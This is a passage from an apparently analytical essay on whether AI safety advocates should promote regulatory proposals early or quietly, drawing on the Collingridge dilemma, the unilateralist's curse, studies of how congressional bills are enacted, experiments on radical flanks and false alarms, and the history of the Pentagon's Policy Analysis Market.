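More uncertainty made waiting more attractive in this example. When Pindyck widened the range of possible damage without changing the average, the advantage of waiting grew to $506 million, because society would regret the spending more if the pollutant proved harmless. Applying that result directly to AI would be unwise, because the example assumes that damage rises in proportion to the pollution, with no point of no return, and that the government can still adopt the policy after ten years. People who fear human extinction doubt both assumptions.

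### The Collingridge dilemma

Regulation may also get harder while everyone waits. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued in 1980 that society can steer a technology most easily when it is new, but at that stage knows too little about the harms to justify doing so. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes his description of the later stage: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". In the model, waiting raises v because people learn how to write a better law, but lowers q because companies and their customers come to depend on the technology.

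Collingridge preferred decisions that are easy to correct, meaning people can discover a mistake quickly and fix it cheaply. If nobody knew what fixing a mistake would cost, he favoured the option with low fixed costs, and he wanted society to keep several options open. He did not conclude that governments should regulate everything early. By his standard, a reporting duty that expires unless legislators renew it is probably a safer early rule than a permanent licensing agency.

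Genus and Stirling complain that Collingridge does not explain how to decide who is affected by a technology, or how those people could gain influence over more powerful interests. His dilemma is about when society should control a technology. It also leaves out a possibility that matters to advocates, which is that a failed early attempt at control makes the next one harder.

The dilemma is also less strict than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that governments have often managed new technologies well when the harm came about in a familiar way, since even a disruptive invention does not change the chemistry of its pollutants. In these cases, supporters of regulation often failed once or twice before winning, as the harm grew and controls became cheaper. If AI followed this pattern, an early defeat would do little lasting damage.

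But the article describes AI as one of the hardest technologies to manage, because the name covers many different activities. Rules for "AI" as a whole may restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones, or developers may avoid the rules with small changes. The article also says that letting regulation catch up gradually works only if no sudden collapse or irreversible loss happens first.

### The unilateralist's curse

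The model treats the advocates as a single decision-maker, but in practice any of several groups can make a proposal public. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analyse this problem, which the careers guide had warned about, in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose that publishing a proposal now would do harm, and that five groups each have a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. With ten groups it is about 89%. In general, for N groups that each have a chance p of making the mistake, it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

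None of these groups has to be selfish or reckless. Their estimates can be right on average, but the most optimistic group decides for everyone. When a project needs unanimous support, the most pessimistic group decides instead. If five groups must all sign a sound proposal and each has a 20% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, there is a 67% chance that at least one will block it.

The calculation assumes that the groups make independent mistakes. Advocates who read the same essays and talk to the same officials will often make the same mistake. If their judgements were identical, the chance of publication would be only 20%. The true figure is probably between the two.

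Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people reduce their willingness to act alone by just enough to cancel the bias. They suggest starting with discussion, since groups that share their evidence may come to agree. But the groups may not all know of one another, well-informed people can still disagree, and a discussion about whether to go public may leak.

A group can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. Its decision to publish makes a difference only if every other group has held back, and their restraint is evidence that publishing is a bad idea. In one version of the paper's model, two groups should each act only if the benefit they estimate is more than about half the typical error in such estimates. With four groups, the estimated benefit should be at least as large as the typical error. The paper concedes that few people could do this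 calculation in practice.

The remaining remedy is for each group to follow the collective decision when acting, even if it still disagrees in private. The groups might follow an existing rule, hold a majority vote, or act on how they think such a vote would go. In the example with five groups, a majority would wrongly approve publication only about 6% of the time. In 1974, American microbiologists similarly agreed by consensus to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium lasted until participants at the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

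AI advocates would find this harder to copy. Biologists depended on public funding and belonged to a small, closely connected profession. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives both as reasons why research is easier to control than most technologies. But anyone can start a campaign group. It is also unclear who should vote. If only groups able to run a public campaign could vote, this would exclude think tanks that never built that ability because they thought campaigning was unwise.

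Too much conformity is also a risk. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle might have stopped him, but suggest that people may remember the lone actions that went well better than those that went badly. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply, argues that loyalty, punishment and the loss of funding already discourage people from acting alone, so another norm against it would mostly slow progress. The reticence about AI before 2022 fits that description fairly well. One commenter proposed applying the caution to actions but not to thought.

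A movement that cannot stop its members from publishing early has to plan for one of them doing so. If one of the five groups stays quiet, there is still a 59% chance that at least one of the other four publishes. That makes restraint less valuable, though not worthless, since the proposal still stays private 41% of the time. The quiet group also has a reason to finish its draft well before it expects a window, so that it has something better to offer if another group publishes a weak version.

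## How long policy ideas circulate before they are adopted

Early promotion makes more sense if politicians rarely adopt an idea they have just heard of. Political scientists have studied how long ideas take to become law, mostly in the US Congress, and report times from a few weeks to several decades. The times vary partly because policies differ and partly because researchers define an idea differently. Some track the exact wording of a bill, while others track a general aim, such as health insurance for old people, which may be much older than any bill.

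### Kingdon's interviews

Between 1976 and 1979, Kingdon conducted 247 interviews with specialists in health and transportation, including congressional staff, civil servants, political appointees, lobbyists and academics. He did the interviews in four yearly rounds, so he could see which subjects had gained or lost attention. He also added 23 case studies, including some of proposals that never became law, such as the Carter administration's plan for national health insurance.

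The exchange of ideas among specialists "often does take years" and may never end, Kingdon writes in his book, extracts of which appear on the University of Utah page *Garbage Can As a Model of Policy Making*. Proposals sometimes gain entirely new elements, but Kingdon thought that specialists more often recombine old ones, so a law can look sudden even though most of its parts are old.

Kingdon warns against waiting until a policy window opens to start designing a solution. His warning applies particularly to the United States, where Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) see an especially strong contrast between how quickly attention shifts and how slowly solutions are developed. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes Kingdon's description of successful entrepreneurs, who "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". That sounds more like quiet preparation than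 a public campaign.

Kingdon's estimate of "years" summarises what he heard and saw. He did not calculate an average by timing a sample of ideas from first draft to enactment. The estimate may also apply less well outside Washington. Cairney argues that smaller governments need less softening up because they often import a solution that another government has already worked out. For example, a state can quickly copy a law that its neighbour may have debated for a decade.

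Later researchers have tested these claims less than Kingdon's fame suggests. Scholars have cited his work more than 12,000 times, but the case studies that apply his framework have had little effect on the theory itself. Mukherjee and Howlett (2015) object in *Who Is a Stream?* that Kingdon left it unclear who the actors in each stream are. This makes softening up hard to measure, because without a list of the specialists, a researcher cannot find out how many of them knew an idea in a given year or whether they liked it better later. Signé (2026) thought that the early stages of policymaking still needed more study.

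### Polsby's fast and slow innovations

*Political Innovation in America* (1984), by the Berkeley political scientist Nelson Polsby, examines eight American policies from the 1940s to the 1960s and divides them into "acute" innovations, which moved quickly from idea to execution, and "incubated" ones, which took longer. According to a summary in Kirkus Reviews, acute innovations come from people close to the responsible agencies, who largely agree with one another and consider few alternatives. Incubated innovations start further from power and go through long research and disputes over alternatives.

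Polsby classed the Truman Doctrine as acute. In February 1947 Britain told Washington that it could no longer support Greece and Turkey. President Truman asked Congress for aid to both countries on 12 March and signed the law in May. Polsby also classed civilian control of atomic energy and the community action programmes of the 1960s as acute.

The idea behind Medicare circulated for twenty years before Congress adopted a version of it. President Truman asked Congress for national health insurance in 1945 and did not get it. Officials then proposed a much narrower plan for older people, which President Johnson signed into law as Medicare in 1965. The American Medical Association fought the proposals for most of those twenty years.

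Polsby's cases show that an idea does not have to spend years in public before a government adopts it. They are less useful for explaining why some ideas move faster. He defines acute innovations by their speed, agreement and closeness to government, so his categories cannot show whether agreement or closeness produces the speed. An emergency could also explain it, since Truman had a deadline that supporters of health insurance never had.

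How long a policy idea seems to have circulated depends on what counts as its origin, and almost any policy will look incubated if distant enough predecessors count. Polsby called the Peace Corps incubated, but Kirkus Reviews objected that it fits only because he linked it to much older ideas about national service and youth groups. John F. Kennedy raised the idea in a campaign speech at the University of Michigan in October 1960, students responded enthusiastically, and he created the agency the following March, less than five months after the speech.

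The fast cases are not very encouraging for groups outside government. Most proposals for regulating AI come from people who do not run the responsible agency, and specialists still disagree about the alternatives. In Polsby's terms, these proposals look like candidates for incubation, unless an official adopts one in response to an emergency.

### Following a random sample of proposals

Polsby chose policies that governments had adopted. In *Bill Sponsorship and Congressional Support for Policy Proposals*, Burstein, Froese and Bauldry (2005) found the same kind of selection throughout research on Congress and criticised it. Most scholars studied enacted laws, important controversies or final votes, and so knew little about the great majority of bills, which never get that far.

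Burstein and his co-authors drew a stratified random sample of 60 policy proposals from the Congress of 1989–90, meaning that they divided the proposals into groups and drew at random from each. They counted identical or nearly identical bills as one proposal, whether members introduced them in one Congress or in several. They measured support by counting the members who sponsored or cosponsored those bills, so they could follow proposals that never came to a vote.

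In a random sample of proposals in Congress, most were generally on the agenda for only a short time, which suggests that most proposals appear and then vanish. If ideas normally went through a long softening up, as a reader of Kingdon might expect, the sample should contain many proposals that slowly gather sponsors from one Congress to the next.

However, a proposal can disappear from this kind of record while its supporters are still pursuing it. The record matches only nearly identical bills, so a proposal drops out if its sponsor rewrites it thoroughly or another member puts its main provision into a larger bill. Truman's plan and Medicare would count as different proposals under this definition, while Polsby treated the whole effort as one long incubation. An idea can therefore circulate for a long time even if each bill containing it is short-lived.

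### Tracing the text of the Affordable Care Act

In *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014) tried to follow ideas from one bill into another, using the Affordable Care Act (Obamacare), the 906-page health reform of 2010. The act's official history is of little help in tracing those ideas, because the Senate took a six-page House bill about mortgage help for service members and replaced its contents with the Senate health plan.

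The researchers collected every version of every bill from that Congress, nearly 29,000 texts, and split them into sections. They counted as a policy idea only wording that sets out what a government, company or citizen can or must do. To find shared ideas, they used an algorithm that biologists use to compare genetic sequences. It starts from ten consecutive words that two sections share and extends the match outwards. Each matching character adds two points and each mismatch subtracts one. A stretch of text that appears in only one section subtracts five points, plus half a point per character. Two sections can therefore differ in places and still score highly.

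One match involved a bill that Senator Jeff Merkley introduced in June 2009 to require employers to give nursing mothers break time and a private place to express milk. The bill never left committee, but very similar wording became part of the Act. Representative Carolyn Maloney had already worked on the subject for several Congresses.

Of the Act's 432 substantive sections, 312 matched sections of 204 earlier bills, and only four of those bills became law on their own. A researcher who tracked only whether each bill passed would have counted the other 200 as failures. In an early test, about a third of the matches that the matching method identified as shared ideas were false, mostly because of standard legal phrases. The researchers then improved their filter but still expected some false matches.

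The comparison began in January 2009, less than a year before the Senate passed its version, and the four bills with the most matches were the committees' own drafts of health reform. The 312 matches therefore do not show that 312 ideas had matured for years. A better indication is that 124 sections, or 29%, matched other bills that the researchers dated to before the committee drafts, though even those bills might have been only a few months old.

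The researchers had to read the history themselves to find older origins. Republicans had introduced bills in 1993 with an individual mandate, the requirement to buy health insurance. The Act's rules on nursing homes matched a bill by the Republican senator Charles Grassley, whose work on them dated back to when he chaired the Senate's ageing committee between 1997 and 2000. These histories support Kingdon's picture, but they cover only a few provisions that the researchers chose to examine.

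The mandate also suggests that ideas do not steadily become more acceptable as they circulate. After seventeen years, politicians knew it very well, but party loyalties had changed, and every Republican in Congress opposed the law that contained it.

Grassley's provisions fared better. Democratic leaders left them in the Act after he announced that he would not support it. Across the Congress, Republicans sponsored only 8.7% of the significant bills that became law, but more than 20% of the bills containing ideas that appeared in later laws. An idea can apparently become law even if its sponsor is politically weak, at least when it is one provision among hundreds.

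Wilkerson and colleagues accept that matching text cannot prove that one bill influenced another. Two legislators may have copied text from the same lobby group, and a bill that later passes may have inspired the bills that resemble it. The researchers found the Affordable Care Act easier to interpret than most laws because its health provisions entered the bill late.

### Proposals that travel inside other bills

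*Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, a LegBranch article, summarises a search by Andreu Casas, Matthew Denny and John Wilkerson for whole bills that Congress had inserted into others over two decades. In a typical Congress, members introduce about 10,000 bills and around 300 become law. When the researchers also counted "hitchhikers", bills that passed inside another bill, these made up about half of all the bills that became law.

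The traffic safety law of 1966 is one example. In 1965, Senator Abraham Ribicoff's bill on motor vehicle safety had 12 cosponsors but made no progress in the Senate Commerce Committee. Early in 1966 the committee's chairman, Warren Magnuson, introduced his own bill, which used much of Ribicoff's wording and became law that year. Ribicoff's effort was useful even though his bill failed. The bill had lacked a sponsor who controlled the committee's agenda, and another few years of publicity might not have supplied one.

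The practice of folding bills into larger ones also makes it difficult to learn much from the careers of individual members. In 2018, Roll Call's *It Can Take Years for a Lawmaker to Get a Bill Enacted* reported that less than a third of then-current House members had a bill become law in their first term. Sander Levin of Michigan, who entered Congress in 1983, waited 23 years. These figures measure how long members wait, which can differ from how long their ideas take to be adopted. A new member may fail with ten different ideas before passing an eleventh that is six months old, and the count leaves out bills that colleagues fold into larger ones.

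### Bills that come back

Bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, and members reintroduce many of them. In the House between 1979 and 2015, reintroduced bills were less likely to succeed. The opposite might be expected if exposure made proposals more acceptable.

This does not show that repetition harms a bill, because easy proposals tend to pass early and the bills that return are disproportionately the difficult ones. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to compare bills that were equally difficult to pass at the start.

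*Bill Reintroduction in the U.S. House* (2025), a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, uses matching text from 2003 to 2023 to study which failed bills return. It finds that members were more likely to reintroduce bills with more cosponsors, particularly cosponsors who had signed early or sat on the relevant committee. Public and media attention also made reintroduction more likely.

That last result is mildly encouraging for campaigners, since it suggests that publicity more often helps a failed bill get reintroduced than prevents it. But popular subjects attract both journalists and sponsors, so publicity may not be the cause. Reintroduction is also a weak sign of progress, because one stubborn sponsor could bring a proposal back for twenty years without winning any new support. A member may reintroduce a bill out of conviction, to please a group of voters, or because the text is already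 written.

### The ideas that nobody traces

Studies that start from enacted laws have a more serious weakness because they leave out the proposals that failed. In a hypothetical case, advocates campaign early for 1,000 proposals, of which 5% become law, and quietly prepare another 20, of which 10% become law. A researcher who studied only the resulting 52 laws would find that 50 of them, or 96%, had circulated in public for years. The researcher might then recommend an early campaign, even though the quiet proposals were twice as likely to succeed.

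Advocates need to know how likely each strategy is to succeed. Polsby's cases and the history of the Affordable Care Act can't show this because they cover only proposals that succeeded. If early publicity discredited an idea so badly that nobody proposed it again, neither would include it.

Burstein's random sample partly solves this because it includes failures. But it covers only proposals that were introduced as bills, so it leaves out ideas that became too embarrassing to introduce and ideas that advocates kept so quiet that no legislator heard of them. The number of sponsors also doesn't show whether a proposal disappeared because it lost its reputation, its sponsor lost an election, or a committee ran out of time. To find proposals that failed because of public exposure, a researcher would have to read the record of each failed proposal and ask the people who dropped it why.

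### Known to specialists or known to the public

An idea can circulate for years without a public campaign. Much of what Kingdon's specialists wrote was public, but they wrote it for others in their field, who might take up the proposal themselves. A campaign asks people who have never thought about the subject to put pressure on politicians.

Introducing a bill when no policy window is open counts as early promotion, but Kingdon also lists introducing bills as an ordinary part of softening up. One senator may file a bill to get comments from committee staff, while another files a similar bill and holds a rally at the Capitol. The text-matching studies would treat the two bills alike. Only the work on reintroduction accounts for publicity, and it measures whether a bill was reintroduced, not whether it passed.

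The histories of individual provisions suggest that a small proposal can become law after circulating only among specialists. Members of both parties worked on the nursing home rules in committee for years before the rules became law as part of the health reform. Three LegBranch contributors think members probably judge hitchhiking bills, which pass as part of larger bills, more on their merits and less on their partisan effects because few people notice them. They have not tested this explanation. If it is right, a loud campaign could remove one of the advantages of such a bill.

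A large proposal cannot go unnoticed in the same way. The nursing home rules had to be part of a major law, which existed because politicians had publicly debated health care for decades. For AI, a duty to report serious incidents might fit into the defence authorisation bill, which Congress has to pass every year. A licensing agency with power to stop the training of a model would probably attract opponents, however quietly it was prepared.

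This affects the values advocates should use in the model of when to go public. The chance that a quiet idea is adopted, q, is likely to be very low if only its authors have read the draft. If committee staff have known the text for years and have already raised their objections, q could be close to c, the chance for an idea that circulated openly and kept its good reputation. Green-Lowe's conversations with NIST were this kind of quiet circulation. Most of the evidence that ideas need years concerns work among specialists, so it gives little reason to think the public must hear about a proposal for as long.

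## Experiments on radical demands, backlash and false alarms

The histories of bills are of little use for estimating d, the chance that an early campaign discredits an idea, because discredited ideas tend to leave no record. Experiments avoid this problem by showing some people a radical demand or an alarming headline and others something milder or nothing, then comparing their opinions. Most of the subjects are members of the public who answer questions online, whereas AI safety advocates mainly need to persuade lawmakers and their staff.

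### Radical tactics and radical demands

Most research on radical flanks, the more extreme wings of social movements, is about radical tactics, such as blocking a motorway to ask for better home insulation. But most early AI proposals are radical demands that advocates make politely, such as asking a committee to halt all AI training.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested radical demands and radical tactics separately. In their first experiment, 1,116 Americans read about two animal rights groups. The first group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or a complete end to eating animals, and it either marched peacefully or blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over delivery trucks and sometimes advocated violence. The experiment used all four combinations of demands and tactics. Everyone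 then read the same description of a second, peaceful group.

The peaceful group got slightly more support when the first group used radical tactics, averaging 5.25 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.01 when the first group only marched. In a second experiment, with 1,656 people and two climate groups, the corresponding averages were 73 and 69 on a 100-point scale. Both differences are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. Participants apparently found the peaceful group less radical by comparison and identified with it more.

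Radical demands did not have this effect. In the climate experiment, the first group demanded either a 15-year phase-out of fossil fuels in cars and buildings or an end to all fossil fuel use within one year. Support for the moderate group averaged about 71 in both cases. Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders learn more from what a group does than from its stated aims, which it can word to make itself look good.

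Calling for an end to eating animals did hurt the group in the animal rights experiment, lowering its support from 4.46 to 2.53, about twice the drop that radical tactics caused. A group calling for an immediate halt to AI training might lose a similar amount of support. But this result shows only that people dislike a group with an unpopular goal, not that they would hold the old demand against it after it asked for something milder, as Levin feared.

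Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that the design also favoured a contrast between the groups. Participants read about both groups in quick succession, and nobody tried to convince them that the two were really the same, as opponents of an AI bill probably would. The contrast may also be weaker when one organisation makes both demands, for example by campaigning for a licensing agency one year and for audits three years later.

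Even the finding about tactics is disputed. The preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* compared responses to a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport and damage to infrastructure in an experiment on a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens. The more extreme the action, the less people supported the group, the climate movement and policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. A more moderate climate group gained no support. In *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Willer and Feinberg had found that extreme protests reduced support for the movement in all six experiments and for its central cause in five.

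Smaller experiments fall in between. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, found that a violent wing increased support for the moderates among 485 British participants. Among 455 Americans, the violence mainly reduced support for the violent wing itself. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, of 178 Australian psychology students and 511 British adults. Extreme protests could alienate people from the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that the protests reduced support for climate action.

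Polls taken around real protests also provide evidence. Support for the environmental group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.4% to 53.7% of the British public after a wave of protests by the more disruptive Just Stop Oil in 2022, according to Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026). The fund has an interest in this result because it gives money to protest groups. Other events could also have contributed to the rise.

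Experiments that compare policies rather than groups are more encouraging for advocates who make radical demands. Reason's *How Political Extremism Sways Presidential Elections and Public Policy* describes surveys that the political scientist Gabor Simonovits ran with about 4,000 people. In one survey, the moderate proposals were to keep the federal minimum wage at $7.25 or raise it to $10.10. Some participants also saw an extreme proposal, either $15.10 or $5.10. Across the surveys, an extreme proposal made the moderate one on the same side look more centrist and increased support for it, though participants' own views did not noticeably change. Several states have since adopted minimum wages of $15 or more, so a demand that looks extreme in a survey may not look extreme later.

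Simonovits and Simpson may have reached different results because they asked different questions. People who see several policies side by side can easily treat the middle one as a compromise, while people who judge an organisation also consider whether they would want to be associated with it. Neither experiment tested an extreme proposal that comes years before the moderate one, which is the usual order when advocates promote an idea early.

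The numbers in a proposal can also influence what people want. In American survey experiments on anchoring, the typical participant who read about a proposed three-day wait for gun buyers preferred seven days, while the typical participant who read about a 20-day wait preferred 21. Numbers unrelated to the policy had almost no effect. An early AI bill might similarly influence how often people later want audits, which would be a reason to publish early but also to choose the figure carefully. A compute threshold is a less promising anchor because few voters know how many computing operations count as a lot.

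Anchoring may carry over to lawmakers fairly well, because experiments have found that reference points influence elected officials too. Sympathy for a moderate group is harder to predict. Congressional staff deal with the same organisations for years and may know who funds them. After meeting a group that wants to ban advanced AI, a staffer might find a request for audits modest, or might assume that both groups ultimately want the same thing. Climate Emergency Fund's review also cites Olzak and Soule (2009), who linked environmental protests to greater attention from legislators, though legislators can pay attention to an issue without supporting the protesters' demands.

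The penalty for taking an extreme position may also depend on who takes it. In *Discounting extreme positions*, Balcells, Martínez and vanderWilden (2025) used a survey experiment to test whether voters punish a far-right party less for its extreme positions when they regard the party as normal. They argue that moderate voters who see the party as normal doubt that it is committed to those positions. If officials think similarly, they might excuse an extreme proposal from a familiar think tank but take it literally from a new campaign group.

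### Backlash from the public and from organised groups

People who advise a movement to wait often predict that the public will turn against a reform that comes too soon. Before the US Supreme Court ruled on same-sex marriage in 2015, some people urged the Court not to go too far, in case a favourable decision caused a surge in anti-gay opinion.

Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2016), in *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes*, looked for backlash, which they defined as a sharply negative and lasting change in opinion, not just angry reactions from people already opposed. They combined online experiments about marriage equality with large surveys and natural experiments, which use the timing of real events. They found no backlash among the public as a whole or among groups already inclined to dislike gay people. Bishin (2016), in *Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash*,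 reported none even among evangelicals.

This is good evidence against one popular theory, but it concerns gay marriage. American opinion on that issue was already becoming more favourable, and many people had firm views. Opinions about AI rules are probably weaker, so a campaign or an accident might change them more easily in either direction.

The finding also raises the question of why so many journalists reported a backlash. Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Elite Mobilization* that the opposition came mainly from organised leaders. In *Elite-Led Mobilization and Gay Rights*, they identify these leaders as primarily white evangelicals, who opposed gay rights partly to increase their own political power. Their campaigns could look like a change in the public mood even while support for gay rights was growing.

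If AI policy works in the same way, favourable polls do little to protect advocates from backlash. The AI industry's election spending would be a better sign of backlash than exit polls. Advocates would also need to worry more about which organised groups a bill threatens than about whether voters find it strange. A reporting duty with heavy fines for small developers could provoke more effective opposition than an unusual proposal that costs nobody much money.

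The research on gay rights does not settle the disagreement between Green-Lowe and Leicht about whether bills create their own opponents. Many evangelical organisations existed long before courts considered same-sex marriage, so their opposition is weak evidence about the academics and small companies that worried Leicht.

Lawmakers might also mistake a well-organised minority for the public. If a senator receives thousands of calls arranged by an industry group, the senator may conclude that voters have turned against AI regulation and vote accordingly. Such a backlash could defeat a bill without changing public opinion, so experiments on voters cannot detect it.

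### False alarms

One fear is that failed warnings about AI will make people ignore later ones. Weather forecasters have the same worry about their own warnings, and much better data on it. About 75% of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, according to *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019).

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, compares parts of the United States with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado follows). Using data on tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, Simmons and Sutter estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in an area's ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%. They controlled for other differences between tornadoes and places, but because false alarms weren't assigned at random, they may have missed something else that makes some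 areas more dangerous.

Survey results are less worrying. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) ran four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Neither a county's actual false-alarm ratio nor the number of warnings it received predicted whether people took protective action. Residents overestimated the accuracy of warnings, and their estimates of the false-alarm ratio did not correlate with the actual ratio. Oddly, people who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter. In another survey, a county's actual ratio did predict how people responded, but again did not predict their estimates of it.

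Simmons and Sutter's evidence deserves more weight on how people behave, because deaths measure behaviour better than questionnaire answers do. The surveys are more useful on reputation, and suggest that people can have a poor idea of a forecaster's record even when warnings are frequent and easy to check. Officials might likewise judge AI forecasters by one or two memorable failures rather than by their full record.

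The wording of a warning may matter too. In a laboratory study by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), participants repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. A slightly lower false-alarm rate did not significantly change how often they followed the advice, though very high rates led to worse decisions. Adding the probability of freezing to the advice led participants to follow it more often and make better decisions. This is a reason for AI safety advocates to give probabilities and not just announce that a disaster is coming. But this helps only if the probabilities reach the audience, and according to Leicht, hedges get lost in short meetings and press reports.

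None of these results shows a drop as large as the one in the simple model of when to go public, where discredit cut an idea's chance of adoption from 40% to 2%. People who experience many false alarms may respond less, but they do not stop responding. If a discredited idea still had a 10% chance, the same as an idea that advocates had kept quiet, an early campaign would be at least as good as quiet preparation in the first of the model's two cases, whatever the risk of discredit. In the second case, the break-even risk would rise from 43% to 67%. Tornado data cannot establish the true figure for an AI bill, but they suggest 2% may be too pessimistic.

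Lawmakers might react more strongly to false alarms than people in the path of a tornado do, for several reasons. Sheltering takes a few minutes, while acting on an AI warning could mean opposing a major industry. Tornadoes also return every year, so residents know the danger is real even if the last warning was wrong, whereas officials have never seen an AI catastrophe. And opponents of AI regulation have good reason to keep a list of failed predictions, while hardly anyone benefits from reminding the public about mistaken tornado warnings.

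However, advocates may find it easier than tornado forecasters to defend their warnings. Everyone soon knows whether a tornado has arrived, but an AI warning often has no clear date, and people can argue for years about whether it was wrong. This protects the advocates' reputation only among people who already trust them. Others may give little weight to a warning that nobody can check.

### Headlines about AI risk

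Another objection to early warnings about extinction is that they distract people from the harm AI already does. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people, 1,500 from Britain and the rest from the United States. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

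Headlines about existential risk made participants think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall, and in the first experiment it rose by 0.18 points. Participants still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the large number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. On balance, a few alarming headlines do not seem to make people take bias or job losses less seriously.

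This is mildly reassuring for advocates who want to speak early, because it suggests that they need not compete with AI ethics researchers for the public's concern. It is weaker evidence about Congress, where a committee with time for one hearing has to choose between two problems that a voter can worry about at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly notes that the experiments leave open how talk of existential risk affects funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

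The headlines also described dangers without making a demand. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants about AI policies and a petition for responsible AI development, but their article focuses on distraction. A closer test of early promotion would show people a demand, such as a pause in training, and then a more modest bill a year later. Before seeing the bill, some would read that the predicted disaster had not happened. Legislative staff would be the best subjects, though far harder to recruit than online survey respondents.

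## Earlier technologies and proposals that surfaced early

Experiments on opinion last minutes or hours, but an idea may need decades to recover from a bad start. Older technologies provide a longer record. This section examines four cases, each for a different risk of going early: a Pentagon betting market for discredit, a Harvard climate experiment for backlash, the first rules on genetic engineering for lock-in, and guidelines on self-replicating nanotechnology for wasted effort. In the first two cases, researchers were trying something new, not proposing regulation, and other people stopped them. AI safety campaigners may therefore have more in common with the opponents than with the researchers.

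### The Policy Analysis Market

A prediction market turns bets into forecasts. Traders buy a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 60 cents implies a 60% chance. The economist Robin Hanson became interested in such markets before the World Wide Web existed, because he hoped they would make public debate more honest.

In 2001 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began funding work on whether markets could forecast political instability and terrorism. The best-known part was the Policy Analysis Market, which Hanson helped design. According to *Prediction Markets Are a National Security Risk*, an analysis by the watchdog group POGO, the contracts would have covered military activity, political instability, economic growth and US casualties, with a focus on the Middle East.

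The plan was public for months before it caused trouble. Hanson's list, *Press Coverage of Robin Hanson and Policy Analysis Market*, includes a television interview about "war futures" on 14 March 2003. On 28 July, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan denounced the project at a press conference. Its website had given the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat as an example of a possible bet. Wyden called the scheme "ridiculous and grotesque", and the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee pressed DARPA to end it. The Pentagon cancelled it the next day, shortly before traders could register. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, had learned of the programme on his way to a Senate hearing.

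The subtitle of Hanson's *The Policy Analysis Market* (2007) calls the project a "thwarted experiment". In a 2026 Cato Institute interview, *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson*, he recalled that one of the main complaints was that the government already paid respected intelligence analysts to make these forecasts. He thinks many people find it distasteful when ordinary traders compete with recognised authorities. That may be part of the explanation, but the senators also had a simpler objection, that people would profit from deaths. The project might have survived the same website if its sponsor had been less notorious. John Poindexter, who ran the DARPA office responsible, had been a central figure in the Iran-Contra scandal of the 1980s, and Congress was already angry about his plans for mass surveillance of data.

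The idea recovered piecemeal. According to Bloomberg Law's *Prediction Markets Get a Lot Wrong, and One Thing Right* (2026), 22 economists published an appeal in *Science* in 2008 to free prediction markets from unnecessary restrictions. In 2011 the intelligence agencies' research arm began funding forecasting tournaments. One of the competing teams, at George Mason University, ran a prediction market that Hanson worked on, in which participants did not stake their own money.

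That change removed the feature that had caused most of the outrage, and it may have sacrificed little. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line*, says that defenders of the Pentagon plan insisted forecasting needed real money, and that an experiment he ran at around the same time showed they were wrong. He has earned his living from prediction markets for 25 years, so he has a stake in the answer. If he is right, the designers lost the project over a feature they could have dropped. They might have learned this from a few months of quiet testing, which could have included showing the plan to a hostile Senate aide.

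Betting for real money later returned on a much larger scale. Kalshi, an American platform, said its customers were trading $1 billion a week by October 2025, according to WBUR's *What happens when you can bet on anything?* (2025). Polymarket, a rival, lists the kind of contract that had horrified the Senate. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket’s War Bets Draw Lawmaker Backlash and Legal Scrutiny* (2026) reported more than $18 million of trading on US strikes against Iran.

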